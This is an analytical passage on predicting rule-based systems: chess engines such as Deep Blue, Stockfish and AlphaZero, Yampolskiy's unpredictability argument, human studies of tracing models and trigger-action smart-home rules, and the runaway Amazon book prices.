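The engine doesn't need all nine scores to find this. Suppose it has finished with A, so White is sure of at least +1. The first reply to B scores 0. Black can choose that reply, so B can't be worth more than 0, and the engine can drop B without looking at the other two replies. In total, it scores seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C and always tried Black's strongest reply first, it would have needed only five. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, after the two running scores the engine keeps, which record the best result each player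 is already sure of. Pruning never changes the value minimax gives the position.

Alpha-beta saves more work as the search gets deeper. With 35 legal moves per position, a search eight half-moves deep leads to 35⁸ final positions, or about 2.25 trillion. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta has to score only 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 of them, about three million. Perfect ordering is impossible in practice because, as Lea notes, anyone who knew the best moves in advance wouldn't need to search. Engines get fairly close by searching to a shallow depth first and using the result to order the moves for the next, deeper search. They also store positions they have already scored in a transposition table, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

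### Deep Blue and the odd rook move

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, used this method on specially built chips. *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a public radio report (Foo, 2014), gives its speed as 200 million moves a second. Its makers said its evaluation function had about 8,000 features. At 200 million positions a second, searching the full tree of eight half-moves would take a little over three hours, and searching the ideally pruned tree would take about 0.015 seconds. In three minutes, Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions, which would take a person checking one every second without sleep more than 1,100 years.

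In the first game, Deep Blue was already losing when, on its 44th move, it played a rook move that lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second because of a bug. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives much the same account in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a computer chess forum thread that includes the programmer Robert Hyatt, reproduces the passages. The machine had been about to play a different rook move. The same bug had made a smaller version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game. It had something to do with how the program handled the clock, and the team had been living with it for over a month.

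The story became famous for the move's supposed effect on Kasparov. In the forecaster Nate Silver's version, which Andy Boyd of the University of Houston repeats, Kasparov could not explain the move, took it for a sign of "superior intelligence" and lost his confidence. This part is much less well sourced than the bug. Campbell offered it as a theory and said he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov denied it through his aide, Mig Greengard. According to *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), Kasparov writes in his own book that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when their position is lost. Kasparov has an obvious motive to say so, but the evidence against his account is mostly other people's guesses about what he was thinking.

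The accounts also seem to differ on when the fault was fixed. In the passages on the forum, Hsu says a colleague fixed it that same night. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) cites the same book for a mysterious move that some outside analysts thought weak and others obliquely strategic. It also attributes the move to a bug, but says the team fixed the bug only after game four. Nautilus doesn't identify the move, so there may have been two faults.

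Hyatt's reaction shows how hard it is to judge such a move from outside. He had written a strong engine, Crafty, and had read Hsu's book in manuscript, but he still called the idea of a random move nonsense at first. By another participant's account, he argued that the rook move might have been the best one the machine could find. He changed his mind when somebody quoted the book. A single baffling move could come from a fault or from a search far deeper than the observer's own, and more chess knowledge doesn't necessarily help the observer tell which.

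The engineers could easily have told them apart, because they had a record of which move the search had ranked first. A run-time monitor, a simple separate program that watches a complex one, could have compared that move with the one about to be played, without any knowledge of chess. A person at the board could not make this comparison, and in the next game Kasparov complained that humans might be interfering.

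In game two Kasparov tried to exploit what he knew about computers. Greengard says that Kasparov had traps that computers always fell for, but that this time the machine played something else. Kasparov wrote afterwards that it had shown "a very human sense of danger". Hyatt's more mundane explanation is probably right. He posted Deep Blue's log for the disputed 37th move, where Kasparov expected the queen to go after a pawn. At search depths 9 and 10, the queen move ranked first, with scores of 53 and 55. At depth 11 its score fell to 32, and a bishop move scoring 37 replaced it. Time ran out during the next level, and Deep Blue played the bishop move. If time had run out one level earlier, it would have played the queen move, as Kasparov predicted. Crafty made the same switch from the queen move to the bishop move on an ordinary computer.

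Kasparov had first expected Deep Blue to be greedy, and he then made the opposite mistake of expecting it to be flawless. Later in the game it blundered and gave him a chance to force a draw, but he resigned. Collins reports that he wasn't looking for chances that he thought a computer would have spotted. Both of his expectations were reasonable summaries of how computers play, but neither could replace running the search.

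### How often people find the engine's move

One way to measure an engine's predictability is to count how often a person picks the same move. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has built statistical models of how often they match, which depends heavily on the position. In *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026), he writes that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when the gap in value between it and the other moves is wider. The engine's next move is easy to predict when only one move avoids disaster, but even a grandmaster is partly guessing when five moves have almost the same score.

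Engines also seem to reach positions where their moves are harder to guess. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) studied games containing over 3.5 million moves and found that people steer towards positions with fewer reasonable moves than engines do when playing each other. An agreement rate measured on human games could therefore overstate how well people would predict moves in engines' games.

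The *Maia* project set out to build engines that imitate people. Its paper, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), compared several engines' moves with those of players rated between 1100 and 1900, from near-beginners to strong amateurs. Among conventional strong engines, a version of Leela, which evaluates positions with a neural network, matched the players' moves most often, at 46 per cent. No version of Stockfish, the best-known open-source engine, matched them as often. Elite players probably agree with engines more often than these amateurs did.

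A random guess among 35 moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so 46 per cent is a lot of agreement. It still doesn't get a forecaster very far into the game. At that rate, and treating the moves as independent, the chance of naming ten in a row is about 1 in 2,400. Someone who was right 60 per cent of the time would get through forty moves about once in 750 million games. (The independence is only rough, because forced moves tend to come in runs.)

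Agreement is also an imperfect measure of prediction, because the players were trying to win their own games, not forecast an engine's moves. Someone who tried to forecast them might allow for the engine's tendencies and do better. Even high agreement doesn't mean that a player is nearly as good as the engine. Regan and colleagues found large mistakes in roughly 4 per cent of human moves, or one or two in a forty-move game, and almost none in engine moves. A player could therefore match the engine on 38 of 40 moves and lose because of the other two. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a paper on cheating, cites evidence that a little computer help at the right moments can affect the result disproportionately.

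The result is much easier to forecast. Chess ratings are built so that a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. Regan and colleagues estimated from move quality that the engines in a 2013 computer championship played at a rating of about 3083. A person rated 2800, near the top of the human scale, should score about 16 per cent against them. The leading engines are now rated above 3600 on computer rating lists, though people play them too rarely for human and computer ratings to be properly comparable. If the gap is 800 points, the person should score about one point in a hundred games. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik played six games against the engine Deep Fritz, drawing four and losing two.

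### Depth, threads and learned scores

Even for someone who can read the code, a hand-written engine's moves are hard to predict, mainly because of search depth. An engine often changes its first choice as it looks further ahead, as Deep Blue did at depth 11, so a forecaster has to know the depth at which the search will stop and then carry out the whole search to that depth. As with Rule 30, nobody knows a general shortcut.

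Time limits add a little more uncertainty. If an engine searches for a fixed time, its depth depends on how fast the computer is running. If another program briefly takes up the processor, the engine may not finish the last level of search and may choose a different move. The operator can avoid this by setting a fixed depth or number of positions instead.

Parallel processing is harder to remove without making the engine weaker. A modern engine splits its work among several threads, streams of instructions that run at the same time and share one transposition table. If thread 1 reaches a position that thread 2 has just scored, it reads the score from the table. If thread 2 had been a microsecond slower, thread 1 would have searched the position itself, perhaps to a different depth, and might have obtained a slightly different score. Such small differences can spread up the search tree, so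 the same engine on the same computer can choose different moves in the same position, even though nobody put any randomness into it.

Deep Blue could also play different moves in the same position. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* reports Hsu's remark that if two moves scored equally, the machine took the first one it found. Its many processors didn't always finish in the same order, so the first move found could change from one run to the next, and a player who had beaten it once couldn't rely on repeating the same moves to win again. Engine programmers accept this race condition because they value the extra speed more than exact repetition. The machine may still be deterministic if its state includes the timing of every processor, but nobody can reproduce that timing.

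Learned evaluation is the most recent development that makes chess engines hard to predict. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions, trained on positions that engines had already evaluated, and in 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation function. People still write the search, but the scores now come from tens of millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Stockfish is therefore no longer purely rule-based, unlike the traditional minimax program that the European Commission uses as an example in its guidance on the EU AI Act.

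It is less clear that the change to learned evaluation made Stockfish harder to predict. The network stays fixed while the engine plays, and its whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every computer. Because learned evaluation did not make the engine random, Stockfish's developers can still check their edits by running a set list of positions on one thread to a fixed depth and counting how many positions the engine searches. If an edit meant only to tidy the code alters the count, they know it has altered the engine's behaviour.

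With the old evaluation, a programmer could print a list of terms and see how much of White's advantage came from an exposed king and how much from an advanced pawn. The network has no such list, so people lost that explanation of the scores. But even a person who understood every term in the old list couldn't predict the move, because the engine applied the list to millions of positions that the person never saw. The change therefore reduced people's understanding of the engine more than their ability to predict it, at least for those who already couldn't follow the search.

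Learned evaluation could even make moves easier to predict, though the Maia figures are only weak evidence for this. Leela's moves matched human moves more often than Stockfish's did, and every version of Stockfish at that time still used hand-written evaluation. But Leela also searches differently, and the players were amateurs. A proper test would have strong players predict the moves of two engines that differed only in their evaluation.

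The more often a chess engine evaluates positions correctly, the more confident a spectator can be that it won't lose to a person.

### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, described this situation in 2008 as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the line and collects much of the debate.

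Yudkowsky argues that an observer can predict a game's result from the engine's goal. Suppose the observer knows that the engine picks moves because they lead towards checkmate, and that it is better than its opponent at finding such moves. The observer can't tell which of several strong moves the engine will choose, but this matters little to the forecast, because the engine will probably choose a good one and many sequences of good moves end in a win.

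If a player chose legal moves by rolling dice, its next move would be even harder to guess than a chess engine's, yet anyone would expect it to lose. Being unable to predict a player's moves therefore doesn't, by itself, help an observer predict the result. Observers are confident that the engine will win because they know its moves are selected for winning and a long record shows that the selection works.

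Chess makes this inference unusually safe. The rules define exactly what counts as winning, and they do not change during the game. No one else can intervene, and the opponent can make only legal moves. In some endings the forecast can even be exact, because an engine can look up the correct result in a precomputed table. Deep Blue had such tables for positions with five pieces left.

The argument fails if any of its conditions is not met. If two copies of the same engine play each other, knowing their goal is not enough to predict which will win, and the game is usually a draw. If the programmer has secretly told the engine to lose, the usual forecast that it will win is almost certainly wrong, because the engine is very good at achieving whatever goal it is given.

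Spectators also don't normally care how the engine wins, even if it gives up its queen and both rooks on the way to checkmate. But someone who had bet on a particular knight surviving the game would learn almost nothing from the forecast that the engine will win. They would have to predict the moves, or persuade the programmer to add a rule that protects the knight. Yampolskiy makes the same point about tasks outside games, where there are countless ways to reach a desired result and most have side effects that people would hate. He adds that people often can't say precisely what the goal is.

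Some guarantees about the engine's behaviour don't depend on its goal or skill. If the move generator lists only legal moves and the engine can play only from that list, it will never make an illegal move. A programmer can prove this from the code without analysing any games. The engine can still play a terrible legal move, as Deep Blue did with its faulty rook move.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, even if its goals are known. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and he argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. That contradicts the definition, so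 the prediction must be impossible.

If you could predict each of Stockfish's moves, you could play as well as Stockfish by using those moves in your own games. People who lose to Stockfish evidently can't do this. Yampolskiy calls the general idea Vinge's Principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He says that Deep Blue's developers didn't know what it would decide on every turn and could predict only that it would try to win.

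A child with a phone can predict Stockfish's moves perfectly by installing the same version, setting both copies to one thread and the same fixed depth, and entering the position. This doesn't make the child as smart as Stockfish at chess. Yampolskiy's proof infers that someone who can predict a system's decisions is as smart as the system, but that only follows if the person predicts without help, and the proof doesn't include this restriction. Yampolskiy could reply that the phone is making the prediction. That would save the proof but make it much less important, since supervisors of machines are allowed to use machines.

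A better reply is that copying may not be practical for the systems he has in mind. A second Stockfish is harmless because its moves stay on the screen, but a copy of a powerful system that acts in the world might do damage itself. To predict the original, the copy would also need the original's inputs in advance.

The proof also leaves out time. Collins mentions that Alan Turing wrote the earliest chess program on paper in 1952. No computer was ready to run it, so Turing worked out its moves by hand. In principle, a clerk who didn't understand chess could do the same for Deep Blue, taking about a thousand years per move. Making the same decisions as the machine wouldn't make the clerk any smarter. If being smarter includes being faster, the proof shows only that people can't predict such a machine before it acts, which is close to Wiener's argument.

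Yampolskiy accepts that people can forecast outcomes, so this objection doesn't contradict him. He says his result allows statistical predictions that beat chance, and he quotes several people who believe we can predict a great deal about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, suggested that if we knew the values of whoever governs a highly advanced civilisation, we could predict roughly what its world would look like. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that physical laws would still let us exclude some possibilities. Nielsen's point applies to chess more easily than Bostrom's, because no engine, however strong, can move a bishop like a knight.

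The remaining claim is that people can't, without help, perfectly predict every action in time for the predictions to be useful. This limit is real, but a forecaster who is right about nine moves in ten doesn't violate it. In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy says in passing that controlling deterministic systems is much easier and theoretically solvable. His example is a noughts-and-crosses program, which people can verify completely from its source code. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions, so a program can check all of them in an instant. A single-threaded chess engine at a fixed depth is just as deterministic, but nobody can check all its positions.

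### What people can add, and what they can learn

For a few years, people who supervised chess engines could play better than the engines did alone. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could use any computers but made the final decision on each move. Collins reports that Kasparov was surprised when two amateurs with three computers won one of these events ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. According to Regan and colleagues, the best teams compared several engines and looked for moves that suited their own plans, instead of playing whatever one engine ranked first.

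Regan and colleagues estimated how well these teams played by analysing 129 games from the finals of three tournaments in 2007 and 2008. They compared them with games between leading engines of the same period and with an engine championship in 2013:

| Players | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, first 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| People with engines, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
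| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

More than half of the human contribution disappears when long endings are excluded, because engines playing alone produced many more of them. The remaining 56 points are suggestive but not conclusive, given the margins of error. By 2013, engines playing alone had almost caught up with the human teams. Regan and colleagues concluded that the human teams' advantage had not lasted, and Kasparov expects the human partner eventually to add nothing. These human supervisors were experts who had a lot of time for each decision and could veto any move, which are better conditions than most supervisors of fast machines have.

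People may still be able to learn from an engine that they can't improve. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish in 2017. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that strong players didn't already have. They looked for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a second network could learn it from examples and it didn't just reproduce what was common in human games.

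Four grandmasters then solved puzzles chosen to illustrate these patterns, studied AlphaZero's own solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first set. This is an improvement in action-level prediction, since the correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero would play.

The study tested only four grandmasters. It had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the patterns and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. The researchers had also discarded every pattern that their second network couldn't learn, so the grandmasters saw only patterns that had already proved teachable. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the gap between a strong machine and its observers can only widen. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero without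 running a copy of it or becoming as strong as it was.

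## Experiments on people predicting small rule sets

Researchers have tested how well people predict programs short enough to print on a page when every rule is visible. People usually beat chance, but they make more mistakes than the size of the programs would suggest. With a chess engine, even grandmasters are partly guessing the next move, because nobody can follow a search through millions of positions.

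### Tracing a model by hand

In the most direct test, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) paid 1,000 people online $3.50 each to work out the outputs of three small models. A computer had fitted the models to data, so they weren't rule-based in the strict sense, but they were fixed by the time of the test and participants could see every number in them.

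A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. With inputs of 30 and 40, weights of 0.2 and −0.1 and a constant of 1, the total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. A formula turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.95, and the answer is yes if that number is at least 0.5. Participants could have skipped the formula, because its result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero. A neural network repeats this kind of sum many times in layers, each working on the results of the one before.

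Each participant traced one model of each type, then had to say what it would answer if one input changed slightly. Every answer was yes or no, and the researchers balanced the questions so that guessing would be right half the time. These are the scores of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried:

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
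|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The scores overstate how many participants could work out the answers, because random guessing would score 50 per cent on either question and 25 per cent on both. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer to the original question guessed at random, only about 54 per cent of people worked it out for the tree, 27 per cent for the logistic regression and 20 per cent for the neural network. On the changed input, the neural network score was not significantly better than chance after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests.

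Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each answer required. Each branch of a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. In their example, a path with five branches takes 17 operations in all and a path with ten takes 32. Accuracy on the trees fell clearly as the number of operations rose.

This may be because errors accumulate over a long calculation. Someone who gets each operation right 99 per cent of the time will complete 17 operations without error 84 per cent of the time, 32 operations 72 per cent of the time and 100 operations only 37 per cent of the time. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. But only the neural networks in their study were that large, so they couldn't tell whether the length of the calculation or the type of model caused the difficulty. When they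 looked at logistic regressions and neural networks separately, they found no clear link between the number of operations and accuracy in either.

The time people took also rose with the number of operations, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. An ordinary processor can do a hundred such operations in well under a millionth of a second.

Being able to run a model by hand doesn't make people good at noticing when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped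 them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at detecting and correcting for the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

Checking a model's arithmetic may leave people less attention for judging whether its answer is realistic. Suppose a model values flats at £4,000 per square metre plus £20,000 per bathroom, and someone enters a flat of 30 square metres with six bathrooms. A careful person can check that £120,000 plus £120,000 is £240,000 and approve the valuation without noticing that a flat that small is unlikely to have six bathrooms.

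### Short pieces of code

Programmers might do better, since they read rules for a living. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) tested 73 participants on "atoms of confusion", very small patterns in the programming language C that they suspected of misleading readers. One is the silent conversion of one type of number into another. For example, storing 1.99 in a variable meant for whole numbers sets the variable to 1.

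Participants worked out by hand what short code snippets would do. Some snippets contained a pattern suspected of misleading readers, and others did the same thing in a plainer way, so any difference in accuracy had to come from how the code was written. The experiment showed that patterns this small can make people misjudge what a program does.

*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the C experiment in Java with 132 computer science students. For seven of the 14 patterns tested, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake when the pattern was present. That range leaves out the other seven patterns, so a list of confusing patterns in C is only a rough guide to those in Java.

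Such patterns are common in working software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted occurrences of 15 of these patterns in 14 popular C and C++ projects and found one every 23 lines on average. At that rate, a 1,000-line program contains about 43. Someone who read each one correctly 95 per cent of the time would get all 43 right about 11 per cent of the time, though many of the mistakes would not affect their prediction.

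People can also predict a program's output correctly without understanding the code, or incorrectly despite understanding it. *Thinking aloud about confusing code* reports both outcomes among professionals and students who talked through code snippets as they worked. For example, two mistakes can cancel out, and someone who understands every line can still make an arithmetic error. Accuracy scores therefore show how well people predict the programs they were tested on, but indicate less reliably how they would do on a slightly different one.

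### Events and lasting conditions

Smart homes and online services let people who have never programmed write rules of the form "if this happens, do that", which connect a trigger to an action. Researchers call this trigger-action programming, and the name of the best-known service, IFTTT, is short for "if this then that". Because the rules look like ordinary English, people can write them easily but can also easily misread them.

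Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, traced many misreadings to the difference between an event and a lasting condition. An event, such as the doorbell ringing, happens at one moment, while a lasting condition, such as rain, is true for a while. For example, given the rule "if it is raining, turn the lights on", many people expect the lights to go off when the rain stops. Under the logic Huang and Cakmak took as standard, the rule acts once, when the rain starts, and the lights stay on until something else turns them off.

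They surveyed 60 online workers about rules of this kind and then gave 42 others a 20-minute test. Here are four of the questions from the test:

| Rule | Question | Answer under the standard logic | Correct, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the time is 6 pm, turn the lights on | Will the lights turn off again? | No | 39 |
| If it is snowing, set the thermostat to 75°F | Will it turn off when the snow stops? | No | 27 |
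| If I arrive home and the time is between 6 and 11 pm, turn the lights on | You arrive at 5 pm. Will the lights turn on? | No | 24 |
| If the doorbell rings and the time is 3:00 pm, unlock the front door for 10 seconds | Would you use this for visitors due at 3 pm? | No | 13 |

The last rule is the most misleading because it requires two events at once. It would act only if the visitors pressed the bell at exactly three o'clock. In the earlier survey, only about 7 per cent of people said that a rule with two such events would never act.

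Participants made the same mistakes when they wrote rules themselves. Huang and Cakmak asked 42 participants to write rules for a thermostat that stayed off unless the outside temperature fell below 40°F. Of these, 33 wrote the rule that turns the heating on, but only six added a rule to turn it off. When asked for a rule that sends an email on days when they got to work by nine, half wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which doesn't send the email if they arrive at 8:55.

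This is not entirely the participants' fault. They could see the whole rule, but nobody had told them which interpretation of it the system used, and a designer could reasonably build a system in which the lights do turn off when the rain stops.

Teaching the convention doesn't seem to be enough, though. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave 30 people a tutorial explaining that IF introduces an event and WHILE introduces a condition, then asked them to repair faulty rules in a simulated house. Ten of the 30 did five tasks each by hand. In 21 of these 50 sessions, the participant still misread one of the keywords, and all 21 ended without a full repair.

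One faulty rule in the simulated house opened a blind whenever the light fell below a set level, even at night. Some participants added a rule that closed the blind at 10 pm and thought this would keep it closed. But the new rule ran only at 10 pm, so the old one could open the blind again five minutes later.

Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, report that non-programmers still often confuse events with conditions, and study which wordings help people tell them apart.

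Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, looked at a wider range of faults. They identified ten kinds, involving the flow of control, timing and mistaken expectations, and showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which contained a fault. For most kinds of fault, people found it harder to predict what a faulty rule would do than what a correct one would do. This makes it harder to find faults by reading the rules.

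Such a fault can be hard to notice. In a flipped trigger, for example, the event and the condition have changed places. Suppose a family wants no open windows while the burglar alarm is on. The rule "when the alarm turns on, if a window is open, close it" sounds right, but it does nothing about a window somebody opens an hour later. Closing that window takes a second rule, in which the window opening is the event and the alarm being on is the condition.

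*Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) studied faults in real home automations and also found more basic errors that laboratory lists like this one leave out, such as wrong formats and mistakes in how a rule reads its data.

### When rules interfere with each other

Most of the faults so far could be found in a single rule. Feature interaction occurs when features that work properly alone behave differently together. Telephone engineers met this problem long before smart locks existed. Call waiting alerts a subscriber who is on the phone to a second call. Call forwarding can send callers to another number when the line is busy. If a subscriber has both features and a second caller rings, the network can't do both. Engineers have to add a rule about which feature takes priority, and the subscriber has to know that rule to predict what the phone will do.

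In *Locked or Not?* (2017), Svetlana Yarosh and Pamela Zave tested whether people can apply a small set of rules, using a door lock with four features and three rules for settling conflicts between them. In one of the 15 questions, a person drives home with a car full of shopping and is still carrying it in five minutes later, and participants had to say whether the door was locked or unlocked. Yarosh adds in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* that nobody got all 15 right and that the person who came closest was a lawyer.

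If people had guessed at random, about half would have been wrong, but 87 per cent were, so they must have shared a mistaken idea of how the lock worked. Yarosh thinks they expected an automated lock to err on the side of staying locked, even when the rules did not make it do so. Because the study was qualitative, the figure is better evidence that people make this mistake than of how common it is.

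Rules can also interfere when no two of them conflict. Imagine a house whose software changes its status to "empty" when the last family phone leaves. The family has written three rules:

- A: When the house changes to "empty", start the robot vacuum cleaner.
- B: When the hall sensor detects movement, change the house to "occupied".
- C: When the house changes to "occupied", unlock the front door.

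Rule A gets the cleaning done while everyone is out. The family usually comes in through the garage, so rule B notices that they are back and rule C saves somebody a walk to open the front door for the shopping. One morning goes like this:

| Time | What happens | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | The last person locks the front door and leaves, and the house changes to "empty" | A | The vacuum cleaner starts |
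| 8:34 | The vacuum cleaner enters the hall | B | The house changes to "occupied" |
| 8:34 | The house changes to "occupied" | C | The front door unlocks |

The front door is now unlocked with nobody at home. If the software also resets the house to "empty" after half an hour without movement, the rules form a loop. Each time the vacuum cleaner finishes and the hall has been still for half an hour, rule A starts it again, so the cycle repeats all day with the door unlocked.

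The front door unlocks by itself only when all three rules are in place, so someone who tested them one at a time or in pairs would never see it happen.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of rules. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten rules give 45 pairs and 50 rules give 1,225. Ten rules give 120 groups of three, and 50 rules give 19,600. At one minute each, a person could check the 1,225 pairs in about 20 hours, but the 19,600 groups of three would take about 41 eight-hour working days.

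These counts leave out order and timing. Two rules can run in either order, which doubles the pairs to 90 and 2,450. If the same event makes one rule lock a door and another unlock it, the door's final state depends on which command comes last. This is a race condition, and a slow radio link could determine the result. Yu and Liu (2021) argue in *TAPInspector*, a paper on verifying such rules, that a sound check has to model both these delays and rules that run at the same time.

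Most pairs of rules are harmless. A rule for the bathroom fan will probably never affect a rule for the garden lamp, and software can skip pairs that have no device in common. But this shortcut would miss the fault with the vacuum cleaner, because Rule A doesn't mention the hall sensor and is connected to it only by the vacuum cleaner driving past. To find the fault, a checking program would need a model of the house as well as the rules.

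### What tools and experience add

With such a model, the family could state a property, such as "no rule unlocks the front door while every family phone is away", and have software check it. If we ignore exact times, the example has only four yes/no values: whether a phone is at home, whether the house counts as occupied, whether the door is locked and whether the vacuum cleaner is running. A program can check all 16 combinations instantly.

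AutoTap, a research system, lets novices state the properties they want, then writes rules that satisfy those properties or repairs existing rules. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves.

Stating a property can still be difficult. In a survey of 447 online participants, the share who wrote a suitable property ranged from zero to more than 90 per cent, depending on the scenario. Participants also didn't always object to the patterns that checking tools flag as faults. Palekar (2019) points out that logic alone can catch some errors, but others depend on what the user wanted. For example, the trigger "when the light turns on" is correct unless the user meant "when the light turns on after 6 pm", and a program can't determine from the rule which one the user meant.

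Other tools help people see what their rules do. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) reports that stepping through a simulation of their rules helped 15 people find and understand problems. *SENSATION* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor with separate places for events and conditions. In a test with 38 students, with each task scored from 0 to 2, the average was 1.19 with this editor and 0.98 with an existing one. On a task about closing the windows if it rains while nobody is home, the average roughly doubled, but only from 0.34 to 0.70.

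Zhang and colleagues give the fullest comparison of working by hand and with tools. Of the ten people without tools, five fully solved the easiest task, which only required changing the time in one rule. No more than two fully solved any of the other four tasks.

Another ten participants used a tool that asked them to mark on a timeline what the house had done wrong, and the last ten used one that inferred this from their manual corrections, such as closing a blind that had just opened. Both tools then suggested repairs. People using them still misread the keywords. In sessions with such a misreading, participants found a full repair in 14 of 23 with the timeline tool, 12 of 20 with the other tool, and none of 21 by hand.

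Participants took about 11 minutes per task with the timeline, six with the other tool and five by hand, although work by hand was often quick only because people gave up or settled for a wrong answer. The tool that relied on manual corrections helped less with faults that happened while the occupants were asleep or out, because nobody was there to correct them.

Prior experience seemed to help a little, though its link with success narrowly missed statistical significance. It could also get in the way. In one task, the garage door had to close by itself. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up because they wanted to write a loop that kept checking a sensor, which the system didn't allow. They could have used a single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting anything.

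The experiments probably understate how well people would predict rules at home or at work. Most participants were online workers or students who spent minutes on somebody else's rules. A family would find out about the vacuum cleaner by the first time someone came home to an unlocked door, and a professional programmer who wasn't sure what a snippet did would run it. On the other hand, the programs were tiny, nobody was trying to fool the participants, and they had time to think about the rules.

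People may also be writing fewer of these rules themselves. *FARM* (2026) describes systems that turn a request in ordinary language into a working rule, and reports that vague requests often produce valid rules that don't do what the user wanted. The user then has to spot the problem by reading a rule they didn't write. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who chose between suggested repairs misread the text in 46 of 100 sessions, for example by mistaking "above" for "below", compared with 1 of 50 sessions among people who wrote their own repairs.

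## Trading algorithms and the crashes of 2010 and 2012

In the spring of 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. The two sellers with new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were asking $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 respectively, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). By the next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

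Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains how he watched the page and worked out two rules from the prices alone. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. From the first pair of prices, the rules give:

| Who has just changed their price | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
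| (starting prices) | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| profnath | $2,194,441 | $2,198,178 |
| bordeebook | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| profnath | $2,783,493 | $2,788,233 |
| bordeebook | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |

Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, within a dollar of the last figure in the table. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rise tenfold in just under ten rounds. Eight more rounds from the price Eisen saw give a figure within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's price followed, falling to $134.97.

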